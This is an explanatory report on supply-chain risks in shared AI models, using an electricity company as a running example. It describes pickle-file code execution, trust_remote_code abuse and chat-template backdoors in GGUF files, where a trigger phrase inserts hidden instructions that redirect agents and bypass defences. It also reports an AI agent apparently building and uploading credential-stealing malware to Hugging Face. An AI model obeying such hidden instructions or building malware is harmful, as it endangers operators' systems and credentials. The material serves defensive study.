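# Supply-chain security risks in shared AI models and cloud services

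## What does an organisation take in when it uses a shared AI model?

The supply chain of an AI model consists of the companies, volunteers, files and machines through which the model reaches its users. Training a large language model, the kind of program that answers questions, summarises documents and writes code, costs far more than most organisations can spend, so they use one that somebody else trained. One option is an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds) anyone can download and run. The other is a hosted model, which stays on its provider's computers while the customer sends it text over a network and gets text back.

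Both arrangements make the organisation dependent on work it did not do and mostly cannot see. A supply-chain attack exploits this dependence by reaching its victim through a component or service the victim obtained from someone else. Conventional software has the same problem. A shared model inherits it because the model comes with a good deal of conventional software, and it also adds a new element, the weights.

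Suppose an electricity company that runs one region's power lines has ordinary plans for a shared AI model. Its engineers download an open-weight model with 30 billion weights from a model hub, a public site where people upload and download models. They rent computers from a cloud company to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case ten years of maintenance tickets. The finished model reads each new ticket, rates its urgency, and writes short scripts that collect readings from substation equipment. For now, an engineer checks each script before running it. If the company later lets the model run scripts itself, it will have an agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or use a network.

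Airbnb does something similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news item on a congressional inquiry. It runs customised versions of Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese firm Alibaba, on a US-based provider's machines. One of the company's assistants handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

### The parts and who controls them

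The operator downloads a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all the space. At two bytes each, 30 billion of them fill about 60 gigabytes. A configuration file records the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide) and specifies how other software should assemble it. The folder also holds a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It puts markers around the operator's standing instructions and around the ticket so that the model can tell them apart. Every request passes through the template, so altering it changes what the model reads even if every weight is intact.

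A loading library, commonly PyTorch or Transformers, must read these files into memory and build the network before the model can run. Serving software then accepts requests from the operator's other systems, queues them and returns the answers. Many users also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter instead of a whole new copy of the model, and hubs carry many adapters trained by other people. All of this needs a host, meaning a computer with its operating system and often a container (a ready-made bundle of software). The host needs chips for the arithmetic, which have their own drivers and built-in software. Most models on the largest hub are optimised for graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, as Hugging Face (2026), which runs that hub, notes in its spring survey, though Chinese developers now release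 models with explicit support for Chinese chips.

| Part | Who controls it: downloaded model | Who controls it: hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and anyone who alters and re-uploads a copy; the user's own copy then stays fixed until the user changes it | The provider, which can replace them at any time |
| Configuration and chat template | Whoever uploaded the copy; the user can read and edit both | The provider, usually out of the customer's sight |
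| Loading library and serving software | Their maintainers; the user picks the version and installs updates | The provider |
| Adapters | Their authors, or the user who trained them | The provider, even where the customer supplied the training data |
| Host | The user, or the cloud company that rents out the machine | The provider and any cloud company beneath it |
| Chips | The manufacturer, and whoever installs the drivers | The same, with the provider choosing the hardware |

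A user who downloads a model has a copy that no supplier can quietly change, but must secure everything around it. A customer of a hosted model leaves that job to the provider and loses the ability to check it. Many arrangements fall in between. The electricity operator has a downloaded model, but its tickets sit on a cloud company's machines during fine-tuning. Airbnb runs Qwen models on machines belonging to a provider other than Alibaba, so Alibaba does not receive the conversations merely because it trained the model. In public arguments about "Chinese AI" or "American AI", people often confuse who trained the weights with who runs the computer.

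### Why weights are unlike source code

A reviewer can read source code. If a program contains an instruction to send files to an outside address every Friday, a patient reviewer will reach the line with that instruction. Even if a vendor ships only the compiled program, specialists have tools to recover the individual instructions.

Weights contain no such lines. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers *h*, multiplies it by a large table of weights *W*, applies a simple fixed function *f*, and passes the result *f*(*Wh*) to the next layer. Anyone who has the file can carry out every step and get the same results as the developer, but the file contains no description of the behaviour these steps produce. A behaviour such as omitting the password check for certain customers could exist as slight adjustments to millions of numbers, most of which also affect everything else the model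 does. Researchers can explain fragments of a model's behaviour by studying its internal activity, but nobody can yet tell from the weights what the model will do in general.

The dependable way to learn how a model responds to an input is to run the model on it, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Models read text in pieces called tokens, commonly from a vocabulary of around 100,000. With a vocabulary of that size, there are 100,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>500</sup>, possible requests that are only 100 tokens long.

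A model can be called "open" even if its developer has not disclosed how it was made. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of open language model use, Lambert and Brand (2026) count a model as open if its weights are available on Hugging Face, whatever its licence and however little its developer has published about it. A suspicious user of open-source software can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the distributed version. Doing the same with a model would require the training data and code, which developers often withhold, and a budget like the developer's.

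### Three harms, and what falls outside them

Malicious code is program code that somebody planted to act against the organisation running it. It can sit in the files around the weights and run as soon as the library loads them, or it can come out of the model later, in a script that an engineer approves. Keeping the model in-house does not close off this later route, as Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, points out, because the weakness travels inside the code the model writes. (Luria's company, Hirundo, sells modified models as a remedy, but the point holds regardless.)

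Spying means that information reaches someone the organisation didn't intend to share it with. The operator's tickets record which substations are faulty, what equipment they contain and how crews get in. A careless engineer may also have pasted in a password.

Algorithmic influence means steering what people believe, decide or build through the outputs of a model they rely on. For example, a model could rate faults in one manufacturer's transformers as slightly less urgent than faults in others. This would require no hidden program or network connection. Insecure scripts written by a model could count as either influence or malicious code, but the damage comes from a vulnerability in a running program, so it makes sense to group them with malicious code.

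All three involve someone's intent, whether a criminal re-uploads a popular model or a government pressures a developer, while an ordinary bug is an accident. Statistics on flagged models can blur this distinction. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged and found 3,757 of them referenced in public code. The most referenced, with 976 references in 350 projects, was a tiny test model from Hugging Face that developers use mainly in automated checks. A flag identifies a danger worth investigating but does not establish that anyone meant harm.

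If a bug makes the operator's model misread one ticket in a hundred, a trial on a few thousand old tickets will expose it. A trial is less likely to expose a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately hidden in a model or program that appears only under a condition its maker chose. The maker will choose a condition, called the trigger, that trials are unlikely to contain. Intent is also very hard to prove from outside. A model may treat two customers differently because someone arranged it or because its training data was lopsided, and the customer suffers the same loss in both cases.

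Attacks by a model's users are a separate subject. Users may bypass a model's safety rules or use the model to attack others. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites breaches at several large South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By that account, the model came from the attacker rather than a supplier, so the banks' own choice of models would have made no difference.

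### How widely organisations use shared models

Hugging Face held more than three million public models at the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises the hub's summer report and gives the share of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads as 85.6 per cent. Only 1.5 per cent of the models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, so anyone who corrupted one of these popular models could reach many organisations at once.

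The Chinese share of downloads depends on which models are counted. Hugging Face's spring survey put it at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads, the largest of any country. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models between November 2023 and March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones, which gives Chinese models 56 per cent of the combined total. The two figures are compatible because they cover different sets of models. Hugging Face's covers the entire hub, where about half of all-time downloads go to models from individuals and groups without a clear home country. Lambert and Brand track only some 1,500 leading language models and assign each to the country where its developer has its headquarters.

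Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated test systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it counts only once. But other measures also show Chinese models leading among open models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese models produced 72.7 per cent of the open-model text in January 2026, counting only each month's ten most-used models. Among research papers that rely on a single model family, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributes 60.5 per cent of open-weight use to Chinese families.

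The Chinese share is even higher among derived models, which people make by altering an existing one. Chinese models were the starting point for 70 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, up from 10 per cent in November 2023, and nearly all of those came from Qwen. Chinese models are also widely used as a base in countries with strong developers of their own. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that, of 1,845 models South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent had a Chinese base and 35.9 per cent an American one. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the numbers come from a Korean think tank. 华尔街见闻 reports that most open models above 100 billion weights released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were reworked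 from Chinese ones.

Commercial products are harder to survey, and the available evidence is a list of company names. The congressional inquiry used Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as its case studies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Luria adds Thomson Reuters and the legal-software firm Harvey to the list.

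These shares concern the weights, which are one row of the table above. A Brazilian firm that runs Qwen will probably download it from an American company's hub, load it with a library that began at Meta and run it on chips that Nvidia designed. If the firm is suspicious of Alibaba, Qwen's developer, it has reason to be suspicious of these other suppliers too, in proportion to the harm each could do.

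### Why derived models are hard to trace

Even the number of Qwen derivatives is uncertain. Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, and its November report gives more than 170,000. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August. Growth explains part of the spread, but the two August figures differ by a factor of about two.

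It can be hard to know which parent model a shared model was built from. Provenance is the record of where a model came from and what was done to it. On Hugging Face, that record depends largely on a label called base_model, where uploaders name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count derivatives by this label, and Nguyen and colleagues use it to reconstruct lines of descent. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also infers parentage from a model's name and other hints, but this helps only if the name still points to the parent. If an uploader leaves the label blank and chooses an unrelated name, whether through carelessness or to deceive, the model drops out of all these counts.

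Technical comparison helps in some cases. Matching cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, prove that two files are identical, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. So does quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model fits on smaller machines. An investigator who has both sets of weights can look for similarities that suggest a common origin. One who can only send questions to a finished product has much less evidence, and the company selling it may not mention a base model. The congressional report contrasts this with Huawei's telephone equipment, since an inspector can find a radio on a mast, whereas a model can pass through several products under several names.

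Repackagers add a link to the supply chain between a model's original developer and its users. Individuals and unaffiliated groups accounted for 39 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022, and many of them adapt and redistribute other people's models. One such account, Unsloth, ranked third as a source of derivatives in the August report, behind Alibaba and Google. Adapted copies can inherit the original's faults. Nguyen and colleagues describe a small text classifier that was flagged because its file format lets code run on loading. They found 449 public projects that mention it and 24 further models that other people had fine-tuned from it, only four of which had moved to a safer format. They also analysed recurring patterns in the code that loads flagged models and found no sign that developers checked where a model came from.

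When the electricity operator fine-tunes the model, it will create another version, which its engineers will save on an internal server under a name like "grid-assistant-v2". Unless one of them records which upload they started from, the next team to use it will have no label showing where it came from.

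## Who could tamper with a shared model, from what position and why?

An attacker could have altered the electricity operator's model at any of several points before it reached the company's internal server, and the damage they could have done depends on their position in the supply chain. Security specialists describe this in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and know, and what they want. "A foreign government might have tampered with it" is too vague to be a threat model, because an engineer can't tell from it whether to check a file, a supplier's staff or a rented machine.

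### Four questions about an attacker

Two American catalogues supply most of the vocabulary for describing these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. *ATLAS* (2020), which the non-profit MITRE still updates, divides attacks into 16 tactics, or intermediate goals, such as learning about the victim or stealing passwords. Each tactic includes specific techniques, which MITRE labels feasible, demonstrated or realized. For a shared model, the two catalogues can be reduced to four questions.

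A supply-chain attacker needs to be able to change a component. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* lists the possible targets as hardware, data and its labels, software, and the model itself. It adds that some attackers need secondary access to complete the attack. For example, a doctored model on an isolated server could copy details of substation faults into the scripts it writes, but a spy would still need some way to collect those scripts.

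Unlike a criminal who will steal passwords from anyone, an attacker who targets one particular company must also know something about it. MITRE's reconnaissance tactic covers reading a victim's research papers, blogs and public files. If one of the company's engineers gives a conference talk about fine-tuning the model, an attacker learns which base model the company uses and can download the same one to practise on.

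Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by which property of the system they harm. An availability attack stops or slows the system, an integrity attack makes its output wrong, and a privacy attack extracts information. A misuse attack gets the system to do something its makers tried to prevent. The taxonomy also lists supply-chain attacks, although a supply chain is a route that could serve any of these goals. Spying is a privacy attack and algorithmic influence is an integrity attack, while malicious code can do almost anything.

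Attackers also differ in how long their change must survive. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by how long they take to show. Some act within a single request, while others lie dormant in the weights or training data until a trigger appears. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for the slow kind. A password thief may need a program to run only once, but someone who hopes to disrupt the grid in a future crisis needs a change that survives the operator's fine-tuning and trials, and needs the operator to still be using the same model when the crisis comes.

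### Seven positions in the supply chain

| Position | Can change | Knows of the operator | Likely aim | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who uploads a model | Every file in their own upload | Usually nothing | Money, passwords | As long as anyone keeps a copy |
| Thief of a trusted account | Files under a name people trust | Usually little | The same, on a larger scale | On the hub, until the owner notices; in copies, until users replace them |
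| Poisoner of public training data | A sliver of what a model learns from | Usually little | Influence, sabotage | Only if it survives filtering and all later training |
| Insider at the developer | Whatever their job lets them touch | Little, unless they can see a hosted model's logs | Bribe, grudge, work for a state | Permanent in downloaded copies, if colleagues miss it |
| The developer | The weights and everything released with them | Little for a downloaded model, a lot for a hosted one | Commercial advantage | Permanent in downloaded copies; as long as it likes in a hosted model |
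| State that compels the developer | The same as the developer | Possibly a lot, from other intelligence | Spying, sabotage, influence | The same, if nobody leaks the order |
| Cloud operator | Anything on its machines | The customer's name and data | Spying, perhaps under compulsion | While the job runs, and in any file the customer takes away |

A stranger can easily alter an existing open-weight model, but getting anyone to use the result is hard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that fairly light fine-tuning can weaken or remove such a model's safety training, with little outside oversight. A stranger could use the same access to add new behaviour. Most uploads to Hugging Face attract few downloads, so the stranger must imitate a popular name or offer something useful, such as a version that fits on smaller machines. The stranger controls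 every file in the folder if the operator's engineers choose that upload, but none of the files if they download the model from the original developer's page.

A stranger who steals a trusted account can replace files under a name the engineers already use. The company's existing copy does not change, so the attack reaches the company only if its systems fetch the latest version automatically or an engineer downloads the model before the account's owner notices. Some attackers would not need to steal an account. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries (stores of ready-made software bundles) exposed on the internet. It reports that 70 per cent of them allowed write access and that attackers could also have exploited 1,453 AI models. The percentage covers only exposed registries, so it does not measure how common such carelessness is overall.

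Someone who plants text on public websites is much further from the operator. They might publish hundreds of scripts that handle one brand of substation equipment unsafely and hope that a model developer collects them. Researchers have planted backdoors through training data in experiments, but a real attacker does not control whether the developer's filters keep the pages or whether the operator ever picks that model. A contractor could get closer. MITRE's *Data* describes attackers who corrupt a private dataset by changing the labels that an outside firm supplies. If the operator hired a labeling firm to mark its old tickets as urgent or routine, the firm's staff could teach the model bad priorities by mislabeling them.

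An employee of the developer can alter the weights directly, or alter the data for the last rounds of training, after which little further training remains to undo the change. The developer then publishes the altered model as the official release, with the correct name and hash. The employee has to get the change past colleagues who test the model, and cannot adjust it after the operator has downloaded the model.

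The developer has wider reach and less need to hide, but it cannot change the operator's copy or read the tickets unless software on the operator's side sends them out. If the operator used a hosted model, neither limit would apply. The developer could give one customer different answers for an afternoon and then restore the normal model, and an investigator would have only the customer's own logs as evidence.

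A state that compels a developer to cooperate can do what the developer can, within the same technical limits. But it may know more about the victim, and it can combine positions, for example by ordering a developer to alter weights and a cloud company to hand over tickets. Laws on this differ between countries, but every government has some power over companies on its territory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its foreign partners warn that malicious actors could exploit any part of the AI supply chain, from training data to hardware. One of those partners, the US National Security Agency, also spies abroad, so a foreign electricity company could reasonably follow its advice and still list it as a possible attacker.

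During fine-tuning, the cloud operator's machines hold ten years of tickets under the customer's name. Without help from the developer, the operator could copy the tickets or swap the adapter before the engineers collect it. Once the engineers move the finished model to their own server, the cloud operator sees no new tickets. MITRE's *Hardware* also covers attackers who manipulate the supply of chips, which the customer still depends on after leaving the cloud.

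### What an attacker gains and risks

Many people who could tamper with a model have no good reason to. An attacker's expected gain is roughly *pV* − *C* − *qL*, where *p* is the chance that the change reaches its target and works, *V* is the value of success, *C* is the cost of the attack, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss that exposure would bring. For a stranger, *L* is close to zero because a new account is free, so an attack can be worthwhile even if it almost always fails. A developer has a much better chance of success but could lose its whole business, even if nobody proved intent, because customers can leave on suspicion alone.

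Wider reach makes an attack more valuable but also easier to discover. Suppose each organisation that runs a tampered model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing something wrong in a year, independently of the others. With 10 organisations, the chance that at least one notices is about 0.1 per cent. With 20,000, it is 1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup>, or about 86 per cent, and one discovery can warn everybody. To reduce the risk of discovery, the attacker could choose a trigger so narrow that only one victim will ever activate it, but that requires detailed knowledge of the victim and still depends on the victim using this model.

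Deniability also matters. A hidden program that sends files to an outside server is hard to pass off as a mistake, but slightly careless scripts are easier to excuse because plenty of innocent models write them. Deniability might appeal to a state, which doesn't bear the developer's commercial losses directly. But exposure would hurt states too. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), analysts see Chinese laboratories' open releases partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad. A proven backdoor in a popular Chinese model would set that effort back badly, and one in an American model would drive foreign customers away from American companies.

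Most attackers also have a simpler option. To read the operator's tickets, a spy could send an engineer a convincing email, steal a password and log in. This works whichever model the company uses, and it lets the spy pick the victim. Tampering with the files around a model is close to ordinary hacking and can be just as easy. Tampering with the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker who cannot get into the network, or who wants to shift decisions in many organisations at once.

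### Why one shared component can fail everywhere at once

Suppose 100 electricity companies each use a component that has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. On average there will be one failure a day, whether the companies use separate components or share one. If separate components fail independently, two or fewer companies fail on most days, and the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. With a shared component, all 100 companies fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. Sharing the component raises the variance of the daily number of failures from 0.99 to 99.

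Electricity companies cope with scattered failures by lending each other crews, spare parts and power. They cannot do this if their neighbours need the same help on the same day.

Real copies of a model fall between these extremes, because fine-tuning and different instructions make them behave differently. Hosted models are closer to the shared case, since one faulty or malicious update can reach every customer within hours, though the provider can also repair them all at once. Downloaded copies stay fixed, but an attacker could give them a trigger that all of them will meet, such as a date. A model has no clock, so it would have to get the date from the text it receives, but maintenance tickets usually include one. Copies can also fail together without an attacker. If one copy mishandles a new type of electrical transformer, the rest may well do the same.

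The danger grows with a model's popularity, whichever country it comes from. Zhang and colleagues note Meta's March 2025 report that its Llama models had passed one billion downloads, so the concern applies to Llama as much as to Qwen. Keeping a second model as a backup helps only if it derives from a different base model, which can be hard to check when provenance information is missing. Even unrelated models may depend on the same loading library.

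### Intent, side effect or chance

Suppose the operator's model gives a low urgency rating to a burnt-out transformer from one manufacturer. Someone may have caused this deliberately, or it may be a side effect of lopsided training data, if most old tickets about that manufacturer concerned trivial faults. It may also be chance, since models usually pick words partly at random and can rate the same ticket differently on a second try. Attack taxonomies are little help here. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, for example, leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy that arise without an attacker.

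Chance is the easiest explanation to test. The engineers could take 1,000 old tickets, copy each one with only the manufacturer's name changed, and have the model rate both versions. Suppose the ratings differ in 100 pairs, and the suspect manufacturer gets the lower rating in 65 of them. If the name made no difference, either version in those pairs would be equally likely to get the lower rating, and a count of 65 or more would occur less than once in 500 tests. But an engineer who ran 500 such tests should expect about one result like this even from an unbiased model, so the test is worth repeating on fresh tickets. A bias that persists could still be an accident of one training run, because two runs on the same data can produce models with different quirks. Only someone who can afford to retrain the model can check that.

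The engineers can check whether the bias is a side effect by running the same test on the model as they first downloaded it. If the bias appears only after fine-tuning, the likely cause is their own tickets, though something that happened on the rented machines could also have caused it. If it was there from the start, they can test models from other developers. A bias shared by several unrelated models probably came from the public text they all learned from. A poisoner could have shaped that text, but the bias more likely reflects what people ordinarily write.

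Signs of deliberate tampering include behaviour that switches on sharply under an odd condition, benefits an identifiable party and has no counterpart in the ordinary training data. If a file's hash differs from the one the developer published, somebody changed the file after release, though perhaps for an innocent reason. The best evidence is examples that someone inserted into the training data, logs of who changed what, internal messages or an employee's testimony, but the operator can obtain almost none of this by itself.

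Outputs alone may never separate intent from a side effect. Bayes' rule shows why. If *E* is the evidence, then

P(intent | *E*) / P(side effect | *E*) = [P(*E* | intent) / P(*E* | side effect)] × [P(intent) / P(side effect)].

If a careful attacker copies the kind of bias that lopsided data would produce, *E* is about equally likely under both explanations. The first ratio on the right is then close to 1, and the test should barely change what the engineers believe. Anyone who treats such a result as proof against a Chinese developer, or an American one, is relying on their earlier suspicion. The engineers should correct the ratings whichever explanation is true.

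### China's warning about American models

Chinese officials also worry about American AI. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. In the opening, carried in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), Chen calls AI a new field of strategic competition between major powers.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He said this upgrade speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the development of malware, and so endangers China's critical infrastructure. Martin reports that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, points out that he gave no example of an attack. This part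 of the warning concerns attackers who use a model as a tool, as in the South Korean bank breaches, and not the supply chain.

Another of Chen's allegations does concern the supply chain. According to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily, he wrote that some Chinese users process sensitive information with foreign AI products, which sends the data overseas and causes serious leaks. He also accused foreign intelligence agencies of collecting state data and trade secrets with web crawlers and data mining, but in that account he did not claim they obtained any of it from AI companies.

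Neither Martin nor China Daily reports any claim that an American developer hid a backdoor in a model or put malicious code in its software. Chen objected to closed models and to foreign restrictions on technology. A Chinese company that relies on an American host also risks losing access. Chen did not discuss the use of AI in China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting.

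His point about data leaks rests on how hosted models work. A company that sends its maintenance tickets to a hosted model exposes them to the host, whether the company is Chinese and the host American or the reverse. This exposure does not establish that either host misuses the tickets, and China Daily's account gives no example of a leak.

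## How can a downloaded model file run malicious code?

If the electricity operator's engineers download a model that a stranger uploaded to a hub, a hidden program can reach their computers in several ways. Some take effect as soon as the engineers load the model. Others take effect only if a person or an agent runs a command that the model produces. None requires the attacker to change the weights.

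### Pickle files contain instructions

A newly trained model exists only in a computer's memory. To share it, the developer must save it as a file from which another computer can rebuild it. Many developers use pickle, a saving method built into the programming language Python, because it can store almost any Python object.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains where this flexibility comes from. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter, which carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results in a stack. Simple instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others look up a Python function by name, call it with arguments from the file and put the result on the stack. At the end of the list, the object on top of the stack becomes the loaded model.

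A pickle file can name functions to call for legitimate reasons. For example, a library might save the name of a function that reads weights from a second file when the model loads. But a pickle file can also name the function that passes commands to the operating system, and an attacker needs to add only a few instructions to call it with a command of their choice. The command runs while the model loads, with all the permissions of the engineer who loaded it. The remaining instructions can then build a working model, so the engineer notices nothing.

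Programmers have known about this danger since at least 2011. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold one model) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel came only as pickle files.

One defence is a loader that permits only a short list of harmless functions. PyTorch has such a loader and made it the default in version 2.6. However, Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 contained a model that needs functions missing from the list, so the loader rejects it. To load such a model, users must extend the list or switch the protection off, and some libraries switch it off for them. Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that reads a library's source code to work out which functions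 its models need and blocks the rest. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic, but also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

Other formats can contain operations too. Models made with Google's TensorFlow library are programs. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) built one that reads a file and sends it over the network when someone uses the model to make a prediction.

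### Code that the user agrees to run

Some models have a design that the Transformers library does not yet support. Their developers can supply Python files that define the network, and an entry in the configuration file points the library to them. The library runs these files only if the user has set the trust_remote_code option. A user who sets it agrees to run a stranger's code, which starts before the library reads any weights.

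The software-security company JFrog found an attack that used this route on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, and two pickle files carried the same code in case the victim loaded those instead. The chat template also contained code meant to escape the restricted environment in which templates normally run. The attacker's code collected passwords and access keys from the server's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A server that downloads models already connects to that site, so the traffic would look ordinary unless the victim had blocked uploads to it.

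JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the same account, now under another name, published a model that contained no weights. Tools that inspect pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The attack failed, but such attacks are probably worthwhile for more people now that agents can do the work in a few hours.

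A user who refuses consent can still be at risk if the library runs files other than the ones it checked. In July 2026, the security company Zafran described such flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, which is downloaded about seven million times a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library fetched a model in two successive requests and looked for custom code only in what the first request returned.

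One flaw arose when the user did not ask for any custom code. The library accidentally turned None, Python's word for "nothing", into the filename None.py and ran that file if the repository contained it. The consent check did not look for this file. Another flaw let an attacker change the configuration between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart. Even a gap this short can be exploited in a popular repository. If a repository gets 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, then on average 100,000 × 0.3 / 86,400, or about 0.35, of them are in the gap at any moment. An attacker who controlled the repository and briefly switched the file would therefore catch at least one victim in about three attempts out of ten.

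Hugging Face fixed these flaws on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published the details, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Users who had updated since then were safe from them. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. That flaw matters more to an electricity company that runs a language model.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

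Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file cannot make it call a function. Independent security audits have supported the format's reputation for safety.

An attacker can still use the custom Python code and the chat template, because they are in other files. A company that accepted weights only in safetensors would have kept out the pickle files in JFrog's case but not the model without weights. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors one, and a carelessly written script can still download the pickle copy. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both received 1.7 billion downloads a month. Converting a file to safetensors also doesn't remove harmful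 behaviour trained into the weights.

A model file that contains only data can also exploit a bug in the program that loads it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a bug in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Certain values in a model file in the GGUF format could make a calculation exceed the largest number the program could represent and wrap around to a wrong value. The loader could then read or write memory outside the space it had reserved, which attackers can sometimes use to run their own code. The maintainers have fixed this flaw.

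### Chat templates and unread bytes in GGUF files

The GGUF format packs a model's weights, configuration and chat template into a single file. People mostly use it for quantised models, which fit on smaller machines. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Developers usually publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller versions, so someone who wants a GGUF file often has to rely on a third party.

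Chat templates can contain conditions and loops, and Fogel and colleagues show how an attacker can use these to add a backdoor. Let *m* be the conversation and *T*(*m*) the text that the original template makes from it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase *τ* and an instruction *π*. The altered template *T*′ then works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains *τ*, *T*′(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*).
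- Otherwise, *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*).

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may run to hundreds. Unless the trigger appears, the model receives the same text as before and behaves the same way. When it does appear, the template places the attacker's instruction above the operator's standing instructions, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative. For example, when the word "substation" appears, an altered template in the electricity company's model could insert an instruction to add a download command to the script the model is writing, and the engineer would see the script but not the inserted instruction.

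A template usually can't run programs by itself, because Transformers and llama.cpp restrict what templates can do, although some serving software does not. The attack therefore depends on the model following the hidden instruction and on a person or an agent acting on the result.

Fogel and colleagues tested how often models follow hidden instructions, using 18 models from seven families and four programs for running them. In one test, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, and the trigger cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent. In another, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker, which worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, the altered templates did not measurably reduce quality.

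The researchers then tested the method on agents in 3,868 runs across two standard benchmarks. It redirected the agents' use of tools and got past every defence in those benchmarks. Such defences look for suspicious instructions in the user's message or in documents the agent reads, but the template adds its instruction outside both. In trials with working agent software, the researchers stole login details and planted malicious code in a program an agent was writing.

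*BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same approach on classification tasks, where a model must choose from a fixed set of labels, much as the operator's model does when it rates tickets.

These experiments assume that the victim already has the altered file and uses the template inside it, and they do not measure how often that happens. Operators can block this route by setting the serving software to ignore the file's template and use one that their own engineers have read. Better models may not help, because a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow hidden ones more reliably.

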